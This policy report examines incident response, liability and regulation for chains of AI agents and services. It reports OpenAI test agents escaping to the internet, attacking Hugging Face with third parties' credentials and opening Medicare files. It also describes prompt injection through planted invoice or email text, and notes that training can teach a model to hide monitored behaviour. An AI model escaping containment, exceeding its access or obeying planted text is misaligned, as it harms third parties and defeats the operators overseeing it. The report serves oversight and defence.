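According to an analysis in the National Law Review, before restarting a system, operators should rebuild it from versions they have verified, test the monitors and the shutdown mechanism, and replay the incident to see whether the strengthened controls catch it. One replay is not enough, because an attack that works only some of the time can fail by chance. If a hostile invoice originally worked in 20% of attempts and the fault is still there, the attack would fail in all of ten replays 11% of the time. With 20 replays, that chance falls to about 1%.

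The agencies also recommend having people verify the key facts and cross-checking them with models from a different family. After an incident during training, a developer who rewards the model for stopping whatever the monitor detected may teach it to hide the behaviour instead, so recovery must not make later misconduct harder to detect.

NIST Internal Report 8621 summarises the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk, NIST also has a longer-term plan to revise SP 800-61, its main incident response guidance. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that cause harm. An invoice total misread without any attack would belong in Part B.

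Besides the review of logging, the plans include a community for sharing lessons, a task group on agents' capabilities and containment, work on monitoring and tracing, and exercises to find further gaps. Workshop participants also asked for contracts that require vendors to report incidents and provide evidence, because the model provider, the cloud company and the reseller may each hold part of the record.

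### Why prompt injection is not a control incident

The practices concern what the agencies call an SI control incident, in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. A footnote classes actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so prompt injection does not count as the primary cause of a control incident.

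Attacks on an agent need a different repair from cases in which the agent departs from its task without an attacker. If planted text in an invoice makes the payment agent pay a fraudster, the buyer has to block the route by which the text reached the agent. If the agent pays an unapproved account because that is the quickest way to finish its job, filtering invoices won't help, and the buyer has to examine the agent's training, instructions and permissions. Recording both as the same kind of incident would also make it harder to count how often agents exceed their limits without being attacked.

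During an incident, however, the bank sees the same wrong payment in either case, and the buyer may need days to find any planted text. The buyer should therefore stop and repair the system the same way in both cases and classify the incident later. The definition also doesn't specify whether another agent counts as an adversary. If one agent leaves its task and persuades a second to help, the first has clearly taken an uninstructed action, but the second has followed an instruction.

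A control incident doesn't have to harm anyone outside the company. By this definition, agents that escape a test environment have caused one, even if they do nothing afterwards. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

### Hugging Face and Medicare

OpenAI's agents caused two incidents in the summer of 2026 that led to very different warnings. One was the attack on Hugging Face, and in the other an agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

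| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in an OpenAI test have reached the internet, and an internal team notices |
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent opens Medicare files |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI accepts responsibility in public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report on the attack |
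| 10 September | The Australian government learns about the Medicare files |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days after it began, before OpenAI had identified the source. Geo.tv's *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly acknowledged the attack the following week. The Australian government learned of the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened and 15 days after OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack. Parnes (2026) also gives the 84-day figure in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*.

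The comparison doesn't measure how quickly OpenAI passes on what it knows, because Hugging Face detected the attack itself, whereas the Australian government depended on a warning. The 84 days also include both the time until somebody noticed the problem and the time from then until the government heard about it. A contract should limit both periods, since a promise to report within 72 hours of discovery helps little if the provider takes two months to discover the problem.

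The earliest missed opportunity came before either incident. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that OpenAI knew in late May that agents had reached the internet, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI let the evaluation continue. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several missed warning signs. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Under the October definition, the events of late May were already a control incident. The agents carried out much of the later attack within 13 hours, which left little time for a person to intervene.

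### Who has to warn whom

The eighth of the October practices asks operators to notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised, including parties that were not the final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. This would have mattered in July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents attacked Hugging Face using exposed credentials that belonged to other third parties. Parnes, a co-founder of a security company, argues that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The eighth practice makes that criticism partly unfair, but the practices are voluntary and address the companies that run the agents, so a victim can't enforce them and still needs its own plan. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asks companies whether their plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they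 owe their customers.

Existing channels can also leave the victim uninformed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry body, distinguishes continuous sharing of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society from formal reports to a designated authority. A company could do both without telling the supplier whose payment went missing.

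In the invoice chain, each party should warn those who can still limit the damage. The buyer calls its bank about the false account, and the bank contacts the fraudster's bank. The buyer also tells the supplier which invoices remain unpaid, and tells the provider of the invoice-reading service which document caused the error. These first messages need only the account number, the times and a person to call. They should not wait until the cause is certain, because delay gives the fraudster more time.

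Only the document reader's provider knows who its other customers are. Its contract with each customer should therefore require it to warn all those for whom the same planted text could fool the reader, even if only one has lost money. If the provider rents its model from another company, it should warn that company too, because other document readers may run on the same model.

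## Assigning responsibility and setting public rules

Suppose the bank has paid 4,800 euros to a fraudster, and every service met its contract because none had promised to check who owned the account. Paying the wrong person normally doesn't settle a debt, so the buyer still owes the supplier 4,800 euros. The buyer bears this loss unless a contract, a law or an insurance policy shifts it to someone else.

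### What contracts can shift

The buyer can prevent a repeat by listing the conditions for a correct payment and agreeing which company answers for each one.

Even if a supplier breaks its promise, the customer may recover little money, because software suppliers commonly cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the past year. If an invoice reader charges five cents per invoice, a buyer with 1,000 invoices a month pays 600 euros a year, so the cap would cover an eighth of this loss.

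Separate contracts can also contradict one another. Suppose two faults led to a wrong payment, and correcting either would have prevented it. If the reader's contract assigns liability to whoever had the last chance to catch the error, and the bank's contract assigns it to whoever made the first error, each provider can point to the other and the buyer collects nothing. All the contracts therefore need the same rule for dividing a loss.

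Alternatively, the buyer can hire one company to take responsibility for the whole job, as a main contractor does for a plumber's work. That company compensates the buyer and then recovers what it can from the other companies. If one invoice in 10,000 leads to a loss of 4,800 euros, this guarantee costs an average of 48 cents per invoice, almost ten times the reader's fee. The main contractor also needs the right to test and replace the services. In a peer network, where services find partners during the job, the main contractor can't know in advance whose mistakes it may have to pay for.

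Contracts bind only the companies that sign them. The supplier has no contract with the reader's provider, and neither does a member of the public injured by a faulty chain of services.

### What product liability covers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive helps some of those outsiders. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older rules still apply to earlier products. Each member state has to write the directive into national law, so a claimant needs to check the national text.

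The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it took reasonable care. A component can be software or a connected digital service that the product needs in order to work. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the injured person can claim from the manufacturer of the product or of the component, provided that the product's manufacturer supplied the component or agreed to its use. If several companies are liable, the injured person can demand the full amount from any of them.

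In deciding whether a product is defective, a court also considers the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume that defect or link unless the manufacturer disproves it. This presumption could help a patient whose medication app gave the wrong dose after misreading a pharmacy service's answer.

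The buyer of the invoice service cannot claim compensation under these rules. The Directive covers people for death, injury, damaged property and lost private data, but a company that paid the wrong account has lost only money. It would have to rely on its contracts or on national negligence law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence easier to prove in AI cases.

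An assistant that puts together a chain of services for a single job creates another gap in responsibility, because the chain as a whole may have no manufacturer and each service may work as its provider promised.

### Rules for payments and for high-risk AI

Payment law already closes part of the gap in the invoice chain. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a customer approves a transfer, and warn the customer if the two don't match. A bank that skips this check must refund a payment that goes to the wrong account as a result. The rule assigns the missing check to the party that can carry it out, whether a person or an agent placed the order.

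However, a business can opt out when it sends payments in batches, and a customer who ignores a warning bears the loss. The buyer therefore has to make sure that ordinary software in the orchestrator stops the payment when there is a mismatch.

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with AI components, but mainly in systems that it classifies as high-risk. The duties for these systems were postponed this year and now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

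Suppose a company sells a recruitment system that combines a CV reader, a ranking model and an interview scheduler. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its interaction with other systems. Article 25 requires the seller to have a written agreement with its component suppliers that sets out the information, technical access and help the seller needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties.

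The Act thus regulates the supply chain through one responsible provider. It contains much less about independent services that work together on a single job, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include paying invoices.

### Insurance and dependence on one supplier

The buyer could insure against wrong payments, but some computer fraud policies exclude transfers that the customer's own system authorised. Insurers also need to know how losses are related. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 buyers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing 100,000 euros. It expects to pay a million euros a year. If the losses are independent, the total will exceed two million in fewer than one year in 500. If all buyers depend on the same model and one flaw causes every loss, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 100 million euros in the other.

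An insurer could ask its customers which models they use and limit its total payout for failures with the same cause. But the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a report on AI safety research, describes methods for pricing agents' failures and attributing responsibility for them as "still nascent".

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives regulators a working model for finding this kind of dependence. It requires every bank and most other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Before relying on a supplier for an important function, a firm must consider how hard that supplier would be to replace. The contract for such a function must give the firm rights to audit the supplier and a way to leave.

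European supervisors use these registers to identify suppliers that are critical to the financial system. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but none whose main business was AI models. An overseer can inspect these suppliers, issue recommendations and fine those that refuse to cooperate. It can't force them to follow the recommendations, but as a last resort, national supervisors can make banks stop using a supplier.

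Such a register for AI would have to name the underlying model, because five banks might buy payment agents from five vendors that all use the same one. Each bank would see a different supplier, and the shared model would show up only when the registers were combined. DORA also covers only the bank's side of the invoice chain. The buyer isn't a financial firm, so nobody collects information about its invoice reader.

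### What US and Singaporean measures reach

The US measures closest to this problem mostly address companies that develop models. The table describes the two California bills as proposed in 2025. Lawmakers have since amended both, so a company should check the current text and status before relying on either.

| Measure | What it provides for | Whom it addresses | Does it reach a chain of services? |
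|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Standards, open protocols and research | Anyone who chooses to take part | Yes, but it creates no duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Outside audits | Developers of the most capable models | No |
| California SB 813 | Certification by approved private bodies | Developers who seek it | Only as far as a certificate covers a whole application |
| California AB 1405 | A state register of AI auditors | Auditors | Only if somebody hires an auditor to examine the chain |
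| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | No, and it isn't legally binding |

An audit of a developer can still help the buyer, because a flaw in a widely used model affects many services. But the auditor would not see that the buyer's orchestrator skips a check when a database is down.

Of these measures, only the NIST initiative was designed for services that work together. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, sets out three lines of work: industry-led standards, community-maintained open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The research has produced the most visible results, including the October tenets on agent identity. The tenets are design principles, so no laboratory can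 certify a product against them, and they don't establish who pays for a loss. The MCP and A2A projects themselves made the main protocol advances of 2026.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework addresses organisations that use agents. According to Bengio and colleagues, it recommends that they decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. The triggers for approval are high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. A large payment to a new account could meet the first three. The framework is closer to the buyer's needs than a rule for model developers, but it is voluntary, and the buyer can't add an approval step inside the bank's agent.

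### May a service refuse outside agents?

Other services may refuse to deal with an agent even if a company is responsible for it. The leading US case concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, but Perplexity did not label the assistant's visits as coming from an agent, a label that would have let Amazon block them. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site.

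On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban, in what The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes as the first decision by a federal appeals court on whether agents may use online platforms for their users. The ruling, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), depended on the word "accessed" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Amazon had to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers, which means entering them.

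Based on the path of the data, the court held that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Amazon's pages go to the user's own computer. The assistant sends screenshots from there to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The court added that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users accomplices to a crime.

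This reasoning may not protect the services in the invoice chain. If the supplier checker's own server logs in to a company register, the connection does not go through a user's computer. The Ninth Circuit also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort law, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its complaint and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger,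 *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). The latest ruling, reported on 1 December, removed part of the suit but refused to dismiss the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads, which Amazon still has to prove (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

In September Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon argues that an app that buys from other businesses for its users should respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants.

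Amazon has limited means of enforcing this. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that Amazon's terms bind the shopper, not Meta. Websites can also publish a file, robots.txt, that lists the programs they want to keep out. Amazon's file lists 99 programs that should stay off the whole site, but Meta has published no name for Muse that Amazon could add, and programs can ignore the file anyway.

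These disputes give developers a reason not to identify their agents, since an identified agent is easier to block. Rules on identity may therefore work only alongside rules on access. For example, a law could both require agents to identify themselves and limit the grounds on which a dominant service may refuse them.

### Must a platform let rival assistants in?

The EU already limits the grounds on which Google can refuse rival assistants access to Android, its phone operating system. On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to give them the same access to 11 Android features as its own assistant, Gemini. The order rests on the Digital Markets Act, which regulates very large platforms. With that access, users could have a rival assistant book a taxi or suggest replies in a chat app (Pala, 2026, *EU orders Google to open Android AI features, share search data*).

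Google may require assistants to be certified to use five of the features. According to The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026), a certified assistant will be able to draft emails in Gmail, send text messages, place calls and operate other apps by simulating taps. Text planted in an email could therefore lead the assistant to call or message someone else. Independent certifiers approve the assistants free of charge. Google approves the certifiers and can withdraw that approval, but it cannot withdraw certificates they have issued.

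The other six features need no certification. They include continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen contents, with the user's consent. Google can require encryption and isolation from other programs, but can't choose which apps may ask for access. If it believes a feature needs more protection, it can ask the Commission to move that feature to the certified group.

Google objects that the requirements "risk undermining vital privacy and security guardrails", according to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026). Apple, which faces similar demands, says it would have to give any AI system almost unlimited access to a user's device. The Commission replies that Apple failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards, and that Apple asked for a full exemption.

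A platform can use security as an excuse to keep competitors out, but an assistant that reads everything on a screen is also exposed to any hostile text that appears there. A second decision, on sharing Google's search data with competitors, differs by letting Google assess each recipient's security risk first. Most of the Android changes are due by 1 August 2027. Courts can still review both decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU orders Google to open Android, share search data in major shakeup*.

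### Voluntary standards, binding rules or waiting

NIST favours industry-led standards. It argues that without confidence in agents' reliability and ability to work together, the market could fragment and adoption could stall. Voluntary standards can also change quickly, as MCP did when it dropped sessions.

This may not be enough. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives alone did not prevent them. Incentives are also weak in the invoice chain, where the reader's provider bears none of the 4,800-euro loss and so gains little from paying for better defences.

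The EU has chosen binding rules for high-risk AI, for banks' suppliers and for access to Android. Critics fear that such rules may impose a design that is unsafe or soon outdated. The check on payees' names suggests a way to reduce the risk of outdated designs. The law states which check the bank must make and who pays if it doesn't, while the European Payments Council, a banking industry body, wrote a technical rulebook that banks use to carry it out. Lawmakers could treat AI services similarly by requiring a responsible company, usable logs and prompt warnings without specifying message formats.

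Others prefer to wait. The Ninth Circuit declined to create a legal regime for agents because the technology is still developing, and it saw a public interest in not holding the technology back needlessly. The EU has also partly waited by postponing its own high-risk duties. SIPRI's essay argues that the best time to add safety measures is early and brief, because retrofitting them after wide adoption is often expensive. It adds that policymakers and potential adopters in every sector still have time to consider whether adopting AI agents is a good idea.

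Waiting to set rules makes the most sense for technical details that engineers are still changing, and less sense for payments, where agents can already move money and the law has long dealt with misdirected transfers.

### What no company can do alone

More than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to prepare the Singapore Consensus. It sets research priorities rather than policy, but a companion report covers how to manage risks from agents. That report concludes that no single actor controls all the components an agent depends on. Developers, companies that deploy agents, cloud platforms and open-source projects each hold some of the controls.

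The buyer can confirm accounts and limit permissions without anyone's help. Other measures need partners:

- A common protocol helps only if the other side uses it too, which is why Bengio and colleagues call standardisation an area of mutual interest, even among competitors.
- A shared system for reporting incidents would let one reader's provider learn from another's failure. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the accident data that rival aircraft manufacturers pool.
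- Tests of agents from several developers need all those developers to grant access, and nobody can yet require them to do so.

The companion report also recommends that whoever runs the orchestrator keep coherent oversight when agents work across organisations. In the invoice chain, the buyer runs the orchestrator but can't oversee what happens inside the bank's agent. A peer network has no orchestrator. Bengio and colleagues describe the governance of multi-agent systems as a pressing challenge.

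### Who should watch the whole market?

A flaw in one model could misdirect payments at hundreds of companies on the same day, and each company would see only its own losses. The model's developer might notice a pattern but has a commercial reason to play it down. A bank supervisor monitors banks but not the software their customers use to read documents. NIST can publish guidance but isn't a regulator. The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the AI Act's criteria for systemic risk include a model's reach and its number of business users. But each model is classified separately, and a count of users doesn't show how services built on different models depend on one another.

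SIPRI's essay proposes neutral environments for testing how models from different providers interact. It suggests that the International Telecommunication Union, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes or the Frontier Model Forum could coordinate them. The Forum could obtain its members' models most easily, but it would be testing the products of the companies that fund it. A public body would be more independent, but would need a legal right to demand access to the models.

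Testers also need to know which services depend on which models. Sector supervisors could collect this information in registers like DORA's, with a few fields for each AI service: its provider, its model and version, its function, and what replaces it if it fails. A national body could then combine the registers across sectors, match them with incident reports, and share warnings with its counterparts abroad. Attackers could use the combined register to choose which model to target, so the national body would have to restrict access to it and publish only totals.

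Financial markets show how long it can take to build such a system after a crisis. In the flash crash of May 2010, interacting trading programs contributed to a fall that wiped about a trillion dollars off US shares within minutes. Regulators took almost five months to publish their account, partly because no single record covered every exchange and broker. The US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the industry to create one in 2012, but brokers did not begin reporting to it until 2020.
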